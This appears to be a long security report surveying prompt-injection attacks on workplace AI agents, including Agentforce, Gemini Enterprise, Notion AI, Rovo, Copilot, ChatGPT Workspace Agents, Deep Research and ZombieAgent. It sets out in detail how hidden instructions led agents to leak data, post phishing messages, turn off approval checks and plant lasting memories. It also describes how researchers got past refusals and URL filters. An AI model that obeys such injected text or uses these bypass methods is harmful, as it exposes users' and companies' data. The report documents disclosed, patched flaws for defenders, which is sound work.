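Poireault writes that, in the final step, the data left through the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names. Before a browser can load anything from a site, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. If the name is unfamiliar, the query ends up at a directory server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who gets stolen data written into the name will therefore receive it from the lookup alone, even if the browser loads nothing. Antipov describes an ordinary image request with the data in the image's address. This is compatible with Poireault's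 account, because requesting an image from a new site normally begins with a lookup. The employee clicked nothing in either account. Antipov adds that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out.

Zenity found that data could also leak through Slack, which Agentforce can post to. If a message included a link containing customer data, Slack's automatic link preview sent that data out as soon as the message appeared.

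A third flaw let the attacker reach employees as well as records. Agentforce's action for replying to a Slack discussion could post without asking anyone to confirm and without showing clearly who had triggered it. A stranger who filled in a web form could therefore make a phishing message appear in a company's internal chat under the name of its own agent. In 2024, PromptArmor's attacker had needed a Slack account in the workspace to do something similar. Salesforce said in August 2025 that it was adding confirmation to all of Agentforce's standard actions. Antipov describes the Slack reply as part of a standard set, but it lacked confirmation in 2026, perhaps because Salesforce had introduced it later or counted it separately.

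The attack could also be repeated without further work by the attacker. Antipov points out that the hostile lead stayed in the database, so each new request about it could lead the agent to follow the instructions. A hostile email can also stay unread in a mailbox, but usually only one person uses that mailbox, while a whole sales team may work from the same table of leads.

Zenity reported its findings on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the flaw in Trusted URLs on 18 August, and treats the matter as settled from then on. Antipov and 三村 report that Zenity confirmed this fix on 19 August, but they also describe later repairs in Slack. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack posts now showed who was behind them, and by 21 September that they required the user's approval. The fix for data theft therefore came a month before the fix for phishing. SalesBleed has no CVE number,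 according to 三村, and no public material shows that anyone exploited it.

These repairs, too, mostly limit what the agent can send or post. That is a reasonable priority, because a company can't stop strangers from writing to it through a public form. But another mistake in the link check, or a new way for the agent to post something, may let data out again. Zenity argues that the risk extends beyond Salesforce to any agent that reads records from outsiders, can display links or images, and has tools that reach sensitive data.

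### GeminiJack: a shared document or an invitation

Google's Gemini Enterprise has the same combination. It lets employees search and ask questions across their company's Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other sources. In June 2025, Noma found that instructions planted in any of these sources could make it leak corporate data, and reported the flaw to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma published the attack, GeminiJack, in December, after Google patched the flaw.

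*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attacker could share a document, send a calendar invitation or send an email. None of these requires an account at the victim's company. The attack started when an employee's routine search picked up the planted item. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* lists emails, calendars and documents among the data at risk, so a meeting invitation could in principle expose material unrelated to the calendar. Noma calls the attack zero-click because the search triggers it automatically, and EchoLeak is zero-click in the same sense.

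Noma described GeminiJack as an architectural weakness. It also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform that other companies use to build their own search functions. ForcedLeak had specific causes, a lapsed domain and a missing check. *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025) instead attributes GeminiJack to how Gemini handled the content it retrieved while searching, which is the product's central function. The article also says that the flaw affected "millions of users". That makes sense only as a count of people whose data was exposed, because the reports describe what researchers found to be possible, not actual thefts.

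### Notion AI: a CV that edits the hiring list

In the attacks on Salesforce and Google, the attacker could put the text where the agent would find it. The attacks that PromptArmor demonstrated on Notion and Atlassian in 2026 began when an employee uploaded a file.

Notion is an application in which companies keep notes, documents and simple databases. *Notion AI* (2026), hapticpaper's short summary of PromptArmor's findings, describes a demonstration in which a job applicant's PDF CV contained hidden instructions. The user wanted Notion AI to update a hiring tracker. Notion AI made the update, but it also followed the hidden instructions and inserted an image whose address contained the tracker's text.

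As a safeguard, Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside address. But by then the browser had already requested the image, so the data had leaked whether the user accepted or refused. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* attributes this to the application saving the AI's edits before the user approved them.

PromptArmor published while the flaw was still open. On 8 January 2026 it added that Notion had deployed a fix. The original report had gone first to HackerOne, a company that screens reports of security flaws, and Notion's own staff apparently didn't know about it. PromptArmor says they acted immediately once they found out.

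Only a few months earlier, in September 2025, Notion had upgraded its systems for detecting injected text after a similar security concern about its agents, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). Notion said the upgraded systems caught more kinds of injected text, "including those hidden in file attachments". The CV attack still worked, even though it used an uploaded file with hidden text. The detector may have missed this wording or may not have covered this route into the product.

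### Rovo: a switch that turned off less than it seemed to

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across two of the company's products: Jira, where companies track tasks and faults as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide to organising a ticket backlog, the sort of file people find online, and asks Rovo to organise their own tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's server while it works on the request, without asking for approval. A user who reopens the conversation later finds sensible suggestions about tickets and no trace of the theft.

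PromptArmor found that the attack still worked when an administrator had turned off web search in Rovo for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it another way to contact outside servers. An administrator who turned off search to cut Rovo off from outside sites had no obvious way to know this, because the setting described only the search feature and not the other network connections Rovo could make.

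The attacker could take whatever Rovo could read in Atlassian's products, plus anything that connectors let it read elsewhere. PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in other ways, such as in a support ticket or through a connector, though it demonstrated only an uploaded file. A ticket would be more worrying because many companies let customers write tickets and staff have to read them, so the attack wouldn't depend on someone finding a file online and deciding to use it.

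PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number, then did not answer follow-up messages for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

### Who wrote the text, and who was there when the agent read it

| Case | Who could write the text | What made the agent read it |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A member of the same workspace | An employee asked about a key or a colleague's messages |
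| ForcedLeak and SalesBleed | Anyone who could open the company's enquiry form | An employee asked about a sales lead |
| GeminiJack | Anyone who could share a document or send an invitation or email | An employee ran a search |
| Notion AI | A job applicant, or the author of another uploaded file | An employee uploaded the file and asked for an update |
| Rovo | The author of a file found online | An employee uploaded the file and asked for help with tickets |

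An attacker who is a colleague takes the greatest personal risk. In the Slack case, the attacker posted from an account that the company could trace once it knew where to look. When someone outside the company shares a document or applies for a job, the company may have only an email address for them. It can still decide whose files to accept, although turning people away would disrupt some of its ordinary business. It has much less control over who submits an enquiry form. The sender can invent a name, submit the form repeatedly with different wording, and count on staff to process each entry, because the form exists so that staff can answer strangers.

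The amount of data an attack could expose depended little on who wrote the form, document or ticket. The agent used the access of the employee who asked the question, or the access the company had given the agent itself, so an anonymous visitor could obtain more data than some employees could. In Zenity's test, a person with no Salesforce account obtained deal sizes. An administrator who judges the danger by what a contributor is allowed to see will therefore underestimate it.

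A person was present in all of these demonstrations. Poireault writes that SalesBleed worked "without any interaction from the victim", but Antipov and 三村 both describe an employee asking Agentforce to handle the lead. That presence offered real protection only in the Slack AI theft, where the developer could have declined to click. The Notion user got a question, but the answer could no longer change the outcome. The Rovo user saw nothing unusual. The Agentforce user might see a notice that the system had blocked something, but the data had already left by then.

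A company could also have its agent process every new lead or ticket automatically. An attacker would then no longer have to wait for an employee to ask the right question, and no employee would be watching the agent's response. But ForcedLeak's method of sending data out would no longer work, because it relied on an employee's browser to load an image. The attacker would need a method that works without a reader, such as the automatic preview of a Slack message or the agent's own ability to contact outside servers.

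## How can one click on a genuine link be enough?

In the previous cases, the attackers had to plant text and wait for an employee to bring it into the agent's context. A link can remove that wait because some assistants accept a question as part of a web address. If the assistant runs the question as soon as the page opens, the attacker can write the question in advance and the employee only has to click the link.

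### A question written into an address

Search engines have long put the user's query into the address of the results page, so people can bookmark a search or send it to a colleague. Many AI assistants adopted the same convention, and Microsoft (2026) gives examples for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, describes how Copilot ran the text in the address exactly as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter.

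Varonis calls the misuse of this feature parameter-to-prompt injection. A parameter is a labelled value in a web address, and a prompt is the request a user gives to a model. The attacker writes a request, puts it into a link to the vendor's real site, and sends the link by email or chat. The victim's browser is usually signed in already, so the page opens in the victim's session and the assistant works with the victim's access, without the attacker needing a password. Varonis credits two other security companies with earlier work on the same feature, Tenable for ChatGPT and LayerX for Perplexity.

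A defence can try to treat the text of an incoming email or record with suspicion, but here the attacker's text arrives where the user's own request should be. Microsoft lists "content separation", which means distinguishing a user's instructions from outside content, among its protections for Copilot. It is hard to see how that would help when the page passes the attacker's words to the model as the user's instruction. A real user might also well type a request to search the mailbox.

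One click can be enough if the page submits the question as well as filling it in, because the assistant then starts working before the user has read anything. If the page only fills in the question, the user sees an unfamiliar request in the box and still has to press Enter.

Companies already send the public links of this kind, though not to steal data. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence what an assistant remembers. Most were in links behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. These prompts included a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the senders were real businesses, including a security vendor, and some had used free tools made for the purpose. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, and says the effect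 varied between assistants and over time. The finding still shows that people outside research labs know the method and find it easy to use.

### Why link filters and training do little

Filters that protect employees from malicious links rely heavily on where a link leads, and these links lead to Microsoft, OpenAI or Atlassian. Taler of Varonis, who found SearchLeak, writes that the usual tools do not block such a link. The Next Web is more cautious, saying these tools were "unlikely to flag it".

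A filter could also examine the question inside the address. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run over emails, Teams messages and click records to find links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" or "trusted" in the prompt. Microsoft wrote them to catch the marketing links. As published, they would have missed SearchLeak, because its link went to a Microsoft 365 address that contained none of the assistant names they cover. A security team can widen the search, and Taler suggests looking for web-page code or for instructions to put data into image addresses. But the team then has to guess the attacker's wording, and an attacker can keep the most revealing instructions out of the link, as in Reprompt.

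Employees can also be misled, because training teaches them to check where a link leads, and this one leads to a genuine site. Microsoft advises users to hover over a link before clicking, since the browser then shows the full address, including the prompt. That may reveal a short prompt in plain words. But a longer prompt is hard to read because codes replace its spaces and punctuation, and many harmless links into office software look just as unreadable.

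Training has only a small effect even on ordinary phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which over 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns in eight months, and concludes that the training offered "limited value". SC Media's *Black Hat*, reporting on a talk about the study, puts the average improvement at 1.7%. A link to the employee's own assistant probably gives a trained person even fewer warning signs than a typical scam does.

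### Reprompt: instructions that arrived after the click

Varonis found Reprompt in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers and a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The link made Copilot run the attacker's first request, but Copilot had two safeguards against sending data out. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive details from an address before opening it.

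The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle that Copilot could solve only by opening the address. The second safeguard applied only to the first attempt. When they told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results, it removed a secret test phrase from the address on the first attempt but not on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

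This was enough to leak one item per link, and anyone who inspected the link could see which item the attacker wanted. The researchers then had the attacker's server send back further instructions. Copilot opened a page on that server and found a new task, such as adding the user's local time to the next address. When Copilot opened that address, the server received the time and returned another task. In the demonstration, later tasks had Copilot send the user's location, whatever it knew about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. Only the first step was parameter-to-prompt injection. The later steps were indirect prompt injection through web pages, and the attacker could choose each new question based on the previous answer.

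The exchange continued after the user closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) says the data taken in the test included the victim's name, location and details of specific events from the chat history. Varonis's claim that there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take is too broad, because Copilot Personal could disclose only what it had access to, and the test obtained personal details, not company files. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

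### CoSnitch: the user's other accounts

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a second attack on Copilot Personal. A question in the address only filled in the text box, so the user would still have had to press Enter. The researchers found that adding an undocumented parameter made Copilot submit the question automatically. In the Reprompt report, the question ran without this parameter. Varonis does not explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed how Copilot handled these links in between.

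The researchers got the extra parameter from Copilot itself. They asked it how a link might run a prompt automatically, and it replied that this was impossible. They kept asking questions based on its explanations until it listed the parameters it said Microsoft had disabled. They then built a link as Copilot had described, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

CoSnitch could take more data than Reprompt because it used Copilot's connectors to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. The attacker's prompt told Copilot to encode what it found, add it to a web address, and summarise the page at that address. To summarise the page, Copilot first had to request it, which sent the data to the server at that address.

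The report also describes how an attacker could plant a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory, which keeps facts and preferences across conversations. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden text, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction from that text. The instruction stayed in force until the user found and deleted it, even if the user changed passwords. Varonis sums up CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click", but this demonstration started with the user's request for a summary rather than the malicious link. Varonis says a prompt run by the link could write to memory too, though its work on the link concentrated on data theft.

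Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025 and has seen no sign that anyone exploited them. Microsoft released its patch on 18 August 2026. United Nations University says Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 the same day. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers.

### How far the consumer attacks reach into workplaces

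Varonis found both Reprompt and CoSnitch in Copilot Personal, and it states in its Reprompt report that customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. It still presents both attacks as threats to companies, writing that Reprompt bypasses "enterprise security controls" and that CoSnitch takes data from enterprises. The remark about security controls is accurate in a narrower sense because, as Ars Technica explains, the kind of protective software companies install on their computers did not detect the theft. That is a weakness in monitoring and does not mean that Copilot Personal had access to company records.

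However, employees do use private accounts at work. Microsoft's "bring your own Copilot" arrangement lets an employee use a personal Microsoft 365 subscription to get Copilot's help with work documents. According to Microsoft's support pages, the employee can ask about the open document and draft from specific documents they already have access to, but Copilot cannot search the organisation's data through Microsoft Graph. Administrators can switch the arrangement off. Neither Varonis report demonstrates an attack through this arrangement.

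Work data is more likely to be exposed when employees bring it to the consumer product themselves. Reprompt could summarise a user's chat history, including any work problems discussed in private chats, and CoSnitch could access work email if the user had connected a Gmail account that received it. Varonis gives no figures for how common either habit is, so the reports are evidence of a risk to some employees' work data, but not to every company that uses Copilot.

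### SearchLeak: the same entrance in a workplace product

SearchLeak is clearly within scope, because it affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The page accepts a query in its URL so that people can share searches of company data. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. Taler writes that the researchers, who knew the technique from Reprompt, were surprised that it worked in a product with supposedly stronger protection.

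An attacker could therefore send an employee a link that made Copilot find an email and put its title in the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft had designed Copilot to wrap unsafe web-page code so that the browser would display it as plain text, but Copilot did this only after finishing the answer. The browser acts on each piece of an answer as it arrives, so it requested the image before Copilot wrapped the code. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

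The attack got past the content security policy by going through Bing, as ReLeak later did. It used a Bing feature that searches for a picture by its web address, and Bing passed on the email title when it fetched the picture from the attacker's server. Taler points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

The worked example in Taler's report steals only the subject line of an email, which can be valuable because services often put login codes there. An attacker could have stolen much more, because Copilot could also search email text, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Taler mentions salaries and acquisition plans as hypothetical examples of what a company might keep there. The employee would have seen Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd answer.

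Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes no reports of active exploitation. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the organisations that scored the flaw's severity disagreed, even on whether the attack needed user interaction.

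### RovoBlast: one link for any customer

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (7 August 2026) describes the same injection outside Microsoft, in Atlassian's Rovo. This flaw is separate from the one PromptArmor demonstrated with an uploaded guide. Clicking a link opened Rovo's chat and ran the attacker's request, and nothing on the screen showed that the request had come from the link.

The address normally identifies the customer's organisation. If an attacker left that part empty, Atlassian's site sent each person to their own default organisation, so the attacker could have sent the same link to employees of many companies without knowing anything about their accounts.

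Rovo had connectors to services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The researchers sent the data out through its multi-step research tool, which could visit arbitrary websites. They rarely had to work around safeguards. In Reprompt, they had needed to make Copilot repeat its requests, but Rovo usually complied the first time. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

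### AgentForger: a click that created an agent

In the Varonis attacks, the link sent a request to an existing assistant. AgentForger, which Zenity disclosed on 23 July 2026, used a link to create a new agent inside the victim's company.

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let a company's ChatGPT users build agents by describing what they want. Zenity Labs says the user normally opens the builder, picks a template, describes the task, reviews the result, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. Zenity found that the builder accepted both the template and the description from a web address and submitted the description without waiting for the user.

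The Decoder reports that the email in the demonstration offered the employee a time-saving agent template behind a button. When the employee clicked it, the builder followed the attacker's description to create the agent, attach accounts the employee had earlier connected to ChatGPT, and publish the agent. No permission screen appeared, because the employee had already given ChatGPT access to those accounts.

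OpenAI had provided a control that should have limited the damage. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), written before the attack, explains that actions which change or send something need a person's approval by default, but that an agent's author can change this. In AgentForger, the builder treated the attacker's text as the author's instructions and turned off approvals for Outlook. It then started the agent in preview mode, which is for testing an agent before publication but works on the real accounts, so the agent could begin sending email at once.

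The builder also gave the agent several hourly schedules, staggered so that it ran every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker with a preset word in the subject line, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The attacker could then set new tasks without another click.

Zenity Labs then tested what such an agent could do. In response to one emailed task, the agent mapped the organisation's people, roles and current projects. In response to another, it found the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation and a list of employees with their pay. The agent also found passwords in Slack and sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name with a link to a fake login page.

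Zenity Labs says the victim would have had no indication of the attack, but the attacker's tasks arrived in the victim's own inbox, where an attentive person might have noticed them. According to OpenAI's overview, companies on its enterprise plan can get records of new agents, their schedules and each use of a connected account, so a security team that knew to look could have found the agent there.

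According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), every organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed until the fix. The attack worked only on employees who were signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one account. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says that the fix removed the parameter from the address, and that there was no known abuse.

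### What the user could have meant by the click

Zenity compares AgentForger to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page or link makes someone's browser send a request to a site where they are signed in. The site accepts the request because the session is valid, without checking that the user intended it. The comparison also fits the Varonis cases, where each product treated a request as the user's own because it arrived in a signed-in session.

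| Attack | Product | What the user could expect from the link | What the click set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Copilot would open, perhaps with a question | A series of requests for personal details and past chats |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Copilot would open, perhaps with a question | A search of connected email, files or calendars, with the results sent out |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A search page would open | A search of the user's work data, with the result sent out through Bing |
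| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | A chat page would open | A search of company records, with the results sent out by a research tool |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT Workspace Agents | An agent template would open for inspection | A live agent with approvals switched off and the attacker in charge |

Of these attacks, SearchLeak comes closest to doing what the user expects. Someone who opens a link to a search page may well expect a search to run, and one did. But nothing about the page would lead them to expect the search to follow a stranger's instructions and cover their own email, or the result to leave the company.

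The gap between what the employee agreed to and what happened is widest in AgentForger. Of the steps Zenity Labs lists for building an agent, the employee knowingly took only the first, opening the builder. The attacker's text determined the rest, including whether anyone would have to approve the agent's actions. An employee who wanted the template might reasonably have agreed to look at it, but that isn't the same as agreeing to publish an agent that could send email in their name.

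In CoSnitch and AgentForger, the user had already agreed to connect an email or file account to the assistant. That permission defined what the assistant could access, on the assumption that the user would make the requests. The link let an attacker make requests under the same permission, so neither attack had to trigger a new consent screen.

Users who regretted the click could do little about it. Closing the page did not stop Reprompt or CoSnitch, and in SearchLeak the data had left before Copilot finished its answer. With AgentForger, closing the page did not stop the agent once it was live, because it ran on its own schedule. The employee would have had to discover the agent and delete it or switch it off.

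## What changes when agents browse, remember and act through connected accounts?

AgentForger could reach an employee's email, chats and files from a single link because the employee had connected those accounts to ChatGPT. Connectors bring text from several services into one context, so an instruction planted in one service can lead the agent to data in another. Browsing lets the agent contact an outside server without the employee's browser loading an image or following a link. Memory carries text from one conversation into later ones, so injected text can still influence the agent after the employee has closed the chat.

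### A public bug report that exposed private code

Programmers use GitHub to store code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file a bug report, known as an issue, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a hostile issue could make an agent publish information from its user's private repositories. The agent connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

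The attack starts when the user asks the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent fetches them, and the attacker's issue enters its context. The issue contains instructions to read the user's private repositories, which the same connector can open, and to put what the agent finds into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

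In this attack, the data moved from a private part of GitHub to a public part, so the attacker didn't need a server. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the data went to an address the attacker controlled, so a defence could at least try to block the route there. An allow list of domains can't prevent the GitHub leak, because a company that uses the connector has to permit GitHub.

The researchers tested the attack on a demonstration account with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, running Claude 4 Opus. The resulting pull request disclosed information about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the attack could run unattended only if the user had chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs writes that many users do, while DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*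 reports this only as something the researchers suspect. Neither gives a figure.

GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the connector, because the user was entitled to make every request the agent made. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session, a rule Invariant's own product can enforce. In August 2025, GitHub introduced a check on data that agents send to or read from public repositories through the connector (GitHub, 2025). The check looks for secrets such as access keys, so it would probably have missed the salary and the travel plans.

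### What AgentFlayer stole and what it altered

AgentFlayer is Zenity's name for a group of attacks on several companies' agents. Zenity Labs (2025) announced them as zero-click takeovers at Black Hat on 6 August 2025, but *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post by one of the speakers, classes the attack on Google's Gemini as one-click. The post's list of attacks by product shows that only some of them stole data.

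| Product | What the injected text made the agent do | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Find secret keys in the user's files and send them out | A user who uploaded a hostile document |
| Copilot Studio | Hand over customer records and other data | An agent that dealt with outsiders |
| Cursor with Jira | Find secrets in a developer's files and send them out | A developer who let Cursor use tools without approval |
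| Salesforce Einstein | Change customers' email addresses so that the attacker received their mail | A company that had enabled an optional action |
| Gemini and Microsoft Copilot | Mislead the user, for instance with a phishing link | A user who asked about their email or calendar |

The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot Studio exfiltrated data from workplace agents. The attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, did too, if a programming tool counts as a workplace agent. The others corrupted records or deceived the user rather than stealing data. They can still cost a company as much as a leak, for example if an employee pays a supplier's invoice into the attacker's bank account.

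In the ChatGPT demonstration, the user uploaded a document containing tiny white text and asked for a summary. The hidden text told ChatGPT to search the connected Google Drive for keys and put them in the address of an image. OpenAI had anticipated this and checked that an image's address was safe before displaying it. The check blocked the first server Zenity Labs tried, but accepted images stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's customers can log every request for their files, including data added to the address, so the researchers could read the keys there. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, an attacker needed only the victim's email address, but in this demonstration the user also had to upload the file.

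The Copilot Studio attack did not require an employee to do anything, because the agent dealt with outsiders by itself. Zenity Labs attacked a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted as an example. The test shows that an agent of this design could leak data, but doesn't establish that McKinsey's did. Zenity Labs also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but doesn't report how many held valuable data.

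The Cursor attack depended most on a risky setting, auto-run mode, which lets the program use tools without asking for approval. Zenity Labs used this mode in its attack and calls it a common choice because approving every tool call is tiring. Many companies automatically turn emails to a support address into Jira tickets, so an outsider could write the ticket that a developer later asked Cursor to handle. Cursor refused the first hostile ticket but followed a reworded one and leaked an access token stored with the project's code. In another test, it found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer and prepared to send them, but could not do so automatically because the researcher had switched auto-run off as a precaution.

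OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 and Microsoft paid it $8,000 for the reports, and the researchers' injected text stopped working. Cursor's developers called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only sources with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow when the source is a company's own ticket system that outsiders can write to.

### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's servers

The attack on ChatGPT's Google Drive connector relied on the user's browser to load an image. Six weeks later, the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes an attack in which OpenAI's own servers contacted the attacker. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. The user had to connect Gmail and enable web search, which is the normal setup for a report that draws on both.

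The attacker sent the victim an email that looked like a follow-up about a staff restructuring. It contained instructions for the agent, which formatting could hide from a human reader. The victim then asked Deep Research to search the day's email for information about taking on a new employee. The agent read the hostile email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It took the employee's name and home address from the genuine email, added them to a URL and opened it, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

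The researchers needed several attempts to make the attack work. Deep Research rejected a plain instruction to send personal data out. When they disguised the task better, it still treated the unfamiliar web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. They asked the agent about its tools and read what ChatGPT displayed of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt failed and find a tool that opened pages directly. The agent then sometimes opened the address but left out the personal details. It included them after the injected text told it to encode them first, supposedly to keep them secure. Radware believes this worked because the model encoded the details before the request reached a later check, which received only a harmless-looking string.

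The final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but the report doesn't give their number. The researchers also wrote the user's request, in which they told the agent to check every source on the subject of the hostile email. The success rate may be lower with ordinary requests.

In ShadowLeak, the victim's company could see almost nothing, because the data went straight from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker's server without passing through the company's own equipment. Logging the sites that employees' computers contact, running protective software on those computers and restricting what their browsers load don't help against such a request. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser had to start the process, so the browser's policy could limit the route. The ShadowLeak user also saw no image or link. Gmail passed messages to OpenAI, but the user had asked for that, and the transfer would look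 much the same without an attack. The clearest evidence available to the company was the hostile email in the mailbox.

The attacker could also use almost any server. OpenAI had a check on images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open. Radware demonstrated the method only with Gmail but expected it to work through other connectors, including Outlook, SharePoint and GitHub.

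Radware's researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware's shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), describes it in the title as the first zero-click attack of its kind to leak data from the provider's side, but limits that claim to ChatGPT in the text.

### ZombieAgent: one address for each letter

OpenAI responded to this type of attack by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address it found in an email, but only exactly as written, so an attacker could no longer make it add a stolen name to the end. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware's researchers got data out without breaking that rule.

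The attacker's email contains a ready-made address for every letter and digit, all leading to the attacker's server. To send the word "key", ChatGPT opens the address for "k", then "e", then "y". None of the addresses contains stolen data, and ChatGPT doesn't change them. The attacker reads the word from the server's record of the addresses ChatGPT opened. To keep the characters in order, the researchers supplied a separate set of addresses for each position in a block of text. A block of ten characters needs 360 addresses (26 letters and 10 digits for each of ten positions).

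Sending one character per request is slow, so the method suits a password better than a long contract. But ZombieAgent was easier to trigger than ShadowLeak, which required the user to start a Deep Research task. Any request that made ChatGPT read the Gmail inbox could trigger ZombieAgent.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, which is good evidence that it worked outside the researchers' setup. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a news aggregator's summary, ChatGPT is no longer allowed to open links from emails, apart from some well-known public ones. The rule now depends on where an address came from, rather than only on whether ChatGPT had changed it.

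OpenAI's first repair blocked the method that ShadowLeak used to put data into a request, but an attacker could still influence which requests ChatGPT made. A January 2026 news report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, compares such narrow fixes to a highway guardrail designed after a small car crashes, without considering larger vehicles.

### Memory and the next victim

Closing the chat does not stop the attack if the injected text has already been saved in ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default. OpenAI had seen the danger of combining memory with connectors, so it prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and from opening an attacker's address stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

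In this version of ZombieAgent, the attacker shared a file with the user, who gave it to ChatGPT. The file made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT had to find an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and follow its instructions. It also had to save any sensitive information the user shared. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered the user, even in a new chat.

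The stored rule pointed to an email and didn't contain the task itself, so the attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email with the same subject line. AgentForger's attacker later had similar control through messages in the victim's inbox. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent as a zero-click flaw that could give an attacker lasting control. The theft by email was zero-click, but lasting control required the user to share a file with ChatGPT once, and the technical report classes attacks through a shared file as one-click.

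Planted memories can also do harm without sending any data out. The researchers altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. An earlier AgentFlayer attack planted a memory that made ChatGPT recommend malicious software to a programmer. CoSnitch later used Copilot's memory to store an attacker's instruction.

ZombieAgent could also spread. An email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address. An employee's inbox often contains the addresses of colleagues and business partners, so an attacker who started with one address could reach many more people at the same company.

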